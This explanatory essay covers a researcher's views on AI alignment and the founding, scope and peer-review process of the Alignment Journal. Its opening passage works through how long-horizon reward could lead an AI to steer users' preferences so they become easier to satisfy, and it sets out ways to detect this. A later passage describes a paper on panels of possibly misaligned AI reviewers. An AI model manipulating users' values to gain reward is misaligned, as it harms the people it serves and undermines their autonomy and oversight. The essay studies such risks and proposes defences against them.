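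Suppose an assistant earns 6 points a week by giving someone what they want now. It could instead spend ten weeks steering their tastes, earning 4 points a week, and then earn 9 a week because the new tastes are easier to satisfy. Leaving the person alone earns more over ten weeks, by 60 points to 40, but steering them earns more over a year, by 418 to 312. Training that rewards an AI for satisfying people over a long enough period could therefore be enough to make it manipulate them, even if nobody gives it that goal.

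The mistake would then be hard to see in the data, because once the person's tastes have changed, they choose what the AI expects, and its model of them looks more accurate than before. Collecting more of their choices would only confirm the model. Dezfouli and colleagues' experiment on steering people makes the worry credible, although it changed how people played a short game, not what they valued.

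*Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026) distinguishes hacks that depend on a strange, precise sequence of moves from simple ones that work in many situations. Steering people would probably be one of the simple ones, since skill at winning approval helps with almost any task. If so, developers can't expect it to go away as AIs become better learners.

MacKinlay has proposed ways to detect when an AI is learning to please its judges. One is to track the gap between how much people approve of the AI's answers and how often the answers are correct. If approval rose from 70% to 90% while accuracy stayed at 65%, that could be a sign of the problem. This is a sensible test for questions with known answers, but it can't be applied to what a person ought to want, because there is no known answer to check against.

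For changes in values, he suggests estimating what users would have wanted if the AI had not influenced them. Researchers could give a randomly chosen half of a group an assistant that does not adapt to its user, and see whether the two halves come to want different things. A difference would show influence but not necessarily harm, because people also change their minds for good reasons. MacKinlay titles one of his proposals "Modelling and Mitigating Non-Consensual Human Hacking by Advanced AI", which suggests he would object to influence that users haven't consented to, though a persuasive enough AI might obtain their consent too.

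The case for value learning is still good. People's choices contain information that no list of rules would capture. An AI that knows it is unsure what people want also has a reason to ask them and to accept correction. Some proponents hope AIs can learn from more than behaviour. kave and Garrett, in *Singular learning theory and bridging from ML to brain emulations*, discuss Garrett's plan to use the theory for "ambitious value learning", which aims to capture human values well enough for an AI to act on them directly. If researchers understood how values form inside a mind, an AI could learn from something harder to manipulate than choices. That is a distant hope, so for now AIs have to learn mostly from what people say and do.

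### Agent foundations

MacKinlay comes closest to judging agent foundations in a remark about the history of game theory. He writes that for decades analysts imagined players who worked out their strategies by reasoning alone from a complete description of the game. He says they ignored limits on computing power and uncertainty about the game itself, and did not model learning in any modern sense. He makes an exception for evolutionary game theory, in which successful strategies spread through a population.

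This is unfair to some of the older work. By 1951, researchers were studying players who learn from each other's past moves, and in the 1960s John Harsanyi analysed games in which players lack information about one another. But MacKinlay is right that these theories were not designed to predict what a large neural network will learn.

MacKinlay does not apply the remark to agent foundations, so it is only an inference that he would have similar doubts about an ideal agent such as AIXI. He is not hostile to theory. He studies the no-coincidence conjecture and has said that the organisers of his journal want to keep its opening scope "tight and theoretical".

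*AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* argues that AI engineers build enormous networks without understanding minds, and that people have little prospect of aligning an AI smarter than themselves without a "science of artificial minds". The theory of ideal agents is one place to begin that science, because its results don't depend on how anyone builds an AI. MacKinlay likes game theory for much the same reason, so he could not easily dismiss agent foundations for ignoring those details.

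The repeated prisoner's dilemma shows why both kinds of work are useful. Theorists found the cooperative equilibria by reasoning about ideal players, but experiments were needed to show that ordinary learners fail to reach them. The last-round argument for defecting also comes from reasoning about ideal players, and it may describe a very capable AI better than experiments on simple learners do. Someone who expects future AIs to think a game through in advance has more reason to study ideal agents than someone who expects them to rely on habits from training.

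Ideal agents also have difficulty modelling one another, however. AIXI considers only computable explanations but is not itself computable, so it could not represent another AIXI. Infrabayesianism is meant for such situations.

Opponent shaping avoids this difficulty by giving each agent a crude model of the other, which is also why two LOLA agents crashed in the game of Chicken. If agent foundations produced a workable theory of how agents should reason about their equals, opponent shaping, the approach MacKinlay favours, would be among the first to benefit.

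## How the journal he helps run sorts and judges alignment research

MacKinlay may influence the field more through a journal than through his notes. He and Jess Riedel, a scientist at NTT Research, lead the launch of the Alignment Journal as its managing editors. The team announced the journal in early 2026. *An Alignment Journal*, by Riedel, MacKinlay and colleagues, described its planned policies on 7 April. On 2 September the team published the journal's scope and named its editors, in a post that calls MacKinlay a former CSIRO scientist. On 22 October, MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues announced in *The Alignment Journal* (2026) that the journal was open for submissions. At about that time, its homepage listed four papers under review, for which the editors had found three of the nine reviewers they wanted.

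Riedel originally said submissions might start in April at the earliest. MacKinlay later explained in a comment that much of the work was finding respected researchers who had time to volunteer and agreed on the journal's purpose. The founders also didn't want to announce policies before there was a board to decide them.

### What the journal accepts

The editors want papers whose main claim would still matter if any particular model, dataset or benchmark disappeared. The claim could be a theorem, a proof that something is impossible, or a conceptual argument "precise enough to be wrong". The editors also welcome experiments that test such a claim, and negative results, including failed attempts to formalise an idea if the author can explain the failure.

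The Alignment Journal team judges papers by three criteria. A paper must be correct, it must add to a principled understanding of intelligent systems, and it should be the most valuable thing at least some alignment researchers could read at the time. The more serious a caveat is, the more prominently authors must state it.

Editors reject some kinds of work without review, such as new benchmarks, surveys without deep synthesis, and training methods whose main merit is a better score. Experiments are harder to classify. The editors welcome rigorous studies of misalignment in leading AI systems, but turn away tests of how models tend to behave unless the work offers a conceptual advance. The study of AI teams by Srinivasan and colleagues would probably qualify because it tested an explanation for the unsafe programs, while a study that only ranked models by how often they misbehave probably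 would not.

The journal's scope lists ten neighbouring subjects, including information theory, mechanism design (the design of rules for self-interested parties) and statistical physics. The journal has no sections for different agendas, but each paper on its homepage has several keywords, much like the tags MacKinlay uses for his notes and bibliography. The four agendas fit the scope roughly as follows.

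| Agenda | Work that fits | Editors and advisers who have worked on it |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Theory of what a finding inside a model can establish | Daniel Murfet |
| Scalable oversight | Methods of supervision with an analysed guarantee | Paul Christiano, Geoffrey Irving |
| Value learning | Theory of how AI can represent and combine human values | Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Vince Conitzer |
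| Agent foundations | Most theoretical work | Vanessa Kosoy, Marcus Hutter |

Agent foundations fits the journal best, and the scope lists it alongside decision theory and game theory. Interpretability papers face a stricter test, partly because they have other outlets. Editors reject reports of findings from a model unless they include a formal claim about what such findings can show. In a discussion under *Proceedings of ILIAD* (2025), a progress report on the journal's forerunner, the organisers said good journals already accept almost all interpretability work. They thought abstract and long-term research had no good place to be published.

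One paper under review shows how the agendas can overlap by applying game theory to scalable oversight. It considers a panel of AI reviewers, any of which may be misaligned, that votes on what another AI proposes to do. Suppose a person wants both safety and profit, while one reviewer's only goal is safety and the other's is profit. If both must approve, every approved action leaves the person at least as well off, although neither reviewer shares the person's goals. If one vote is enough, the panel could approve an action that gains 3 in safety and loses 5 in profit, leaving the person worse off by 2. MacKinlay recommends this kind of institution, and the paper proves an exact condition for it. A panel can safely ignore *k* objections only if, whichever *k* reviewers drop out, a weighted sum of the others' interests still covers the person's.

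For now the editors are unlikely to review work on human–AI interaction, cognitive science, governance or practical security. That leaves out much of what worries MacKinlay. A mathematical model of an AI that changes its users' preferences might qualify, but an experiment on real users or a practical plan for governing AI agents probably wouldn't.

### What is wrong with the existing venues

The Alignment Journal team finds fault with every venue where alignment researchers now publish. Universities respect traditional journals, but these journals are slow and expensive, and their editors often don't know the alignment literature. Machine-learning conferences are faster and publish some strong alignment work, but the team says they overvalue short-term gains in capability and rely on a small pool of rushed, poorly motivated reviewers. Workshops attract some good research, but they filter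 it poorly and don't give authors a formal publication that would help their careers. Online forums are the fastest, and a few popular papers get deep scrutiny there, but most get no thorough expert review.

The founders of the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment researchers, were more optimistic about online review. In a passage quoted by Pablo (2022), they say that two decades earlier they might have built a conference or journal, but they expected a forum to offer faster and more comprehensive peer review. Neither side gives figures. Both could be right if forums work well for popular posts but badly for the long, difficult papers the journal wants.

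A new venue can be slow too. The first issue of *Proceedings of ILIAD*, which grew out of a conference on alignment theory, contained nine papers and took more than eight months. The organisers assigned papers at random to other authors, who often had to review work outside their expertise.

### How a paper gets reviewed

The author posts the paper as a preprint and then submits it. A senior editor takes charge and usually recruits an action editor to lead the review. The team is building an AI tool that looks for mistakes an editor can confirm by reading a paragraph or two. At first it will only inform editors, but if it proves accurate, the journal may return flagged papers to their authors automatically.

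Papers that pass this stage appear on the homepage, where researchers can volunteer to review them. The team also uses a language model to suggest reviewers. The team thinks a model may help identify groups that study the same problem under different names, and that an editor loses little by ignoring a bad suggestion.

Reviewers stay anonymous, discuss the paper privately with its authors, and may use AI as they like. The journal may also buy a specialised AI report for about $30, but reviewers would see it only after submitting their own, so that it doesn't steer them. The Alignment Journal team discusses a pilot at the AAAI-26 conference, which gave all 22,977 papers in full review an AI review with no score. Survey respondents rated these above human reviews on six of nine measures, with the biggest lead in finding technical errors. They also complained that the AI was weak at judging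 novelty and significance, and only 13.8% of reviewers said it had changed their evaluation. Models have improved since, so these results may soon be out of date, but they support leaving people to judge a paper's value.

Payment is meant to make reviewers careful and prompt. Under a schedule the team suggested in April, a reviewer earns $100 plus $20 a page, or twice that for an excellent review. Reviewers get another $100 for each week they finish before the four-week deadline, and $300 for writing the public summary. For a 20-page paper, an ordinary review that arrives a week early earns $600, while an excellent review that arrives two weeks early and includes the summary earns $1,500.

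The payment schedule favours care over speed for long papers. For a 20-page paper, an excellent review earns $500 more than an ordinary one, and taking two extra weeks costs the reviewer only $200. For a five-page paper, both amounts are $200, so a reviewer who spends two extra weeks turning an ordinary review into an excellent one earns nothing more.

The team thinks it reasonable to spend about $3,000 a paper on reviewers, since a typical American research paper costs at least $50,000 to produce. It also notes that editors might overpay their friends, that outsiders might think researchers were pocketing charitable money, and that some government scientists can't accept payment. The evidence that payment helps is thin. Organisers of the second ILIAD conference offered reviewers up to $500, and the first reports came promptly, but later replies were slow. The conference deadline may explain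 the promptness just as well as the money.

**Review summaries** are a few paragraphs in which one reviewer explains what a paper does, its weaknesses and who should read it. They address the waste of asking experts to study a paper closely and then telling the public only that it passed. The team tried them at the same conference, under the name "reviewer abstracts". One paper there, by John Dunbar and Scott Aaronson, was about the no-coincidence conjecture, on which MacKinlay also works. An anonymous reviewer described its main result as useful but "a fairly straightforward extension of known results", an assessment authors rarely give of their own work.

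Rejected papers get no summary, however, and authors who can't accept their paper's summary may withdraw the paper. Readers therefore get frank criticism only of papers good enough to publish, while the worst ones circulate as preprints without a warning. The editors plan to name the reviewers of accepted papers by default. This gives reviewers credit, but the team admits that a reviewer who unfairly gets a paper rejected could remain anonymous.

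### Who decides

The eight senior editors have authority over all scholarly decisions, including scope, acceptance and appeals. Until they adopt a formal system, they set policy by consensus. MacKinlay and Riedel run operations and strategy and draft policy proposals, but defer to the senior editors on scholarly questions. They expect to hand their work over to staff and eventually an editor-in-chief. The seven members of the advisory board don't normally handle papers, but one of them may hear complaints about the editors.

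MacKinlay therefore can't use his position to get papers on game theory accepted. He may still have influenced which subjects the journal covers, because the founders had to assemble a board and, as Riedel says, a journal can review a field well only if it has a good editor in that field. One of the senior editors is Murfet, with whom MacKinlay once proposed to study the complexity of neural networks.

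One commenter asked what would happen if AI companies offered money to make their preferred research more prestigious. Riedel thought the risk of bias outweighed the benefit of company funding, but would consider personal gifts from employees. Companies can also influence a journal through its people. Benjamin Van Roy, a senior editor, leads a team at Google DeepMind, and Jacob Tsimerman, an adviser, works at OpenAI. Their expertise is valuable, but the journal needs a firm rule against editors handling their colleagues' papers. In April, the team had not yet settled its conflict-of-interest policy.

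### Philosophy, replications and the value of peer review

Another commenter argued that most of the key questions in alignment are philosophical, and asked whether the journal would accept speculative work that was unclear even to its author. Riedel worried that "even a slight perception of softness" could hurt a new journal in a technical field. He also asked whether reviewers could improve such work, and whether publication would give other researchers any reliable information. But he saw no point in a journal that excluded the work that matters, and invited people to compile a list of exemplary papers.

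The scope published in September includes moral philosophy, and one of the senior editors, Seth Lazar, is a philosopher. The journal can accept very abstract work, but the author must have settled on a claim. This limit is sensible because it lets reviewers check what an argument assumes and whether its conclusion follows. Daniel Herrmann did this for a paper by Abram Demski on updateless decision theory, under which an agent follows the plan it would have chosen before seeing its evidence. Herrmann warned readers that the theorems need strong assumptions, such as that copies of an agent can recognise each other and coordinate. He valued the paper for its clearer concepts, since he found few surprises in the proofs.

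When someone asked about replications, MacKinlay said the journal had no plans to take them yet. He thinks they matter less in machine learning than in the physical sciences, though he would accept them if the board wanted to. He doesn't give his reasons, and replication may still matter in machine learning because results can depend heavily on which training runs researchers report. The journal's scope does include refutations of published results, so it might accept a failed replication but not a successful one.

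The more basic objection is that peer review isn't worth the trouble. In an earlier Alignment Forum debate about founding such a journal, a physicist with several publications said the only useful comment from reviewers had been about a typo in an equation. Another participant said that peer review is mainly quality control, and that the most valuable feedback, such as a suggestion to combine two ideas, tends to come from private documents or online comments. The person proposing the journal replied that forum comments are rarely deep and that outsiders can't see the private documents. The physicist later conceded that review might be good "if done right".

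These are anecdotes, and the journal's plans address them only in part. Better-matched and better-paid reviewers should find more than typos, but they may still spend most of their effort on checking. Others in the debate worried that a journal with little prestige could make good work look worse. One of them thought there would eventually be enough professors at top universities to give a journal prestige. The journal now has senior editors at MIT and Stanford, so it is closer to meeting that condition.

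Riedel hopes eventually to publish papers about a month after submission, and the team has promised to publish its turnaround times and authors' satisfaction. Neither measure would show whether review improves the papers. The Alignment Journal team describes a better kind of test from the ICLR 2025 conference, where an AI suggested improvements to more than 20,000 reviews. Reviewers revised 27% of them, and blinded judges preferred the revised version 89% of the time. Because every author must post a preprint, anyone could compare the journal's papers before and after review in the same way.
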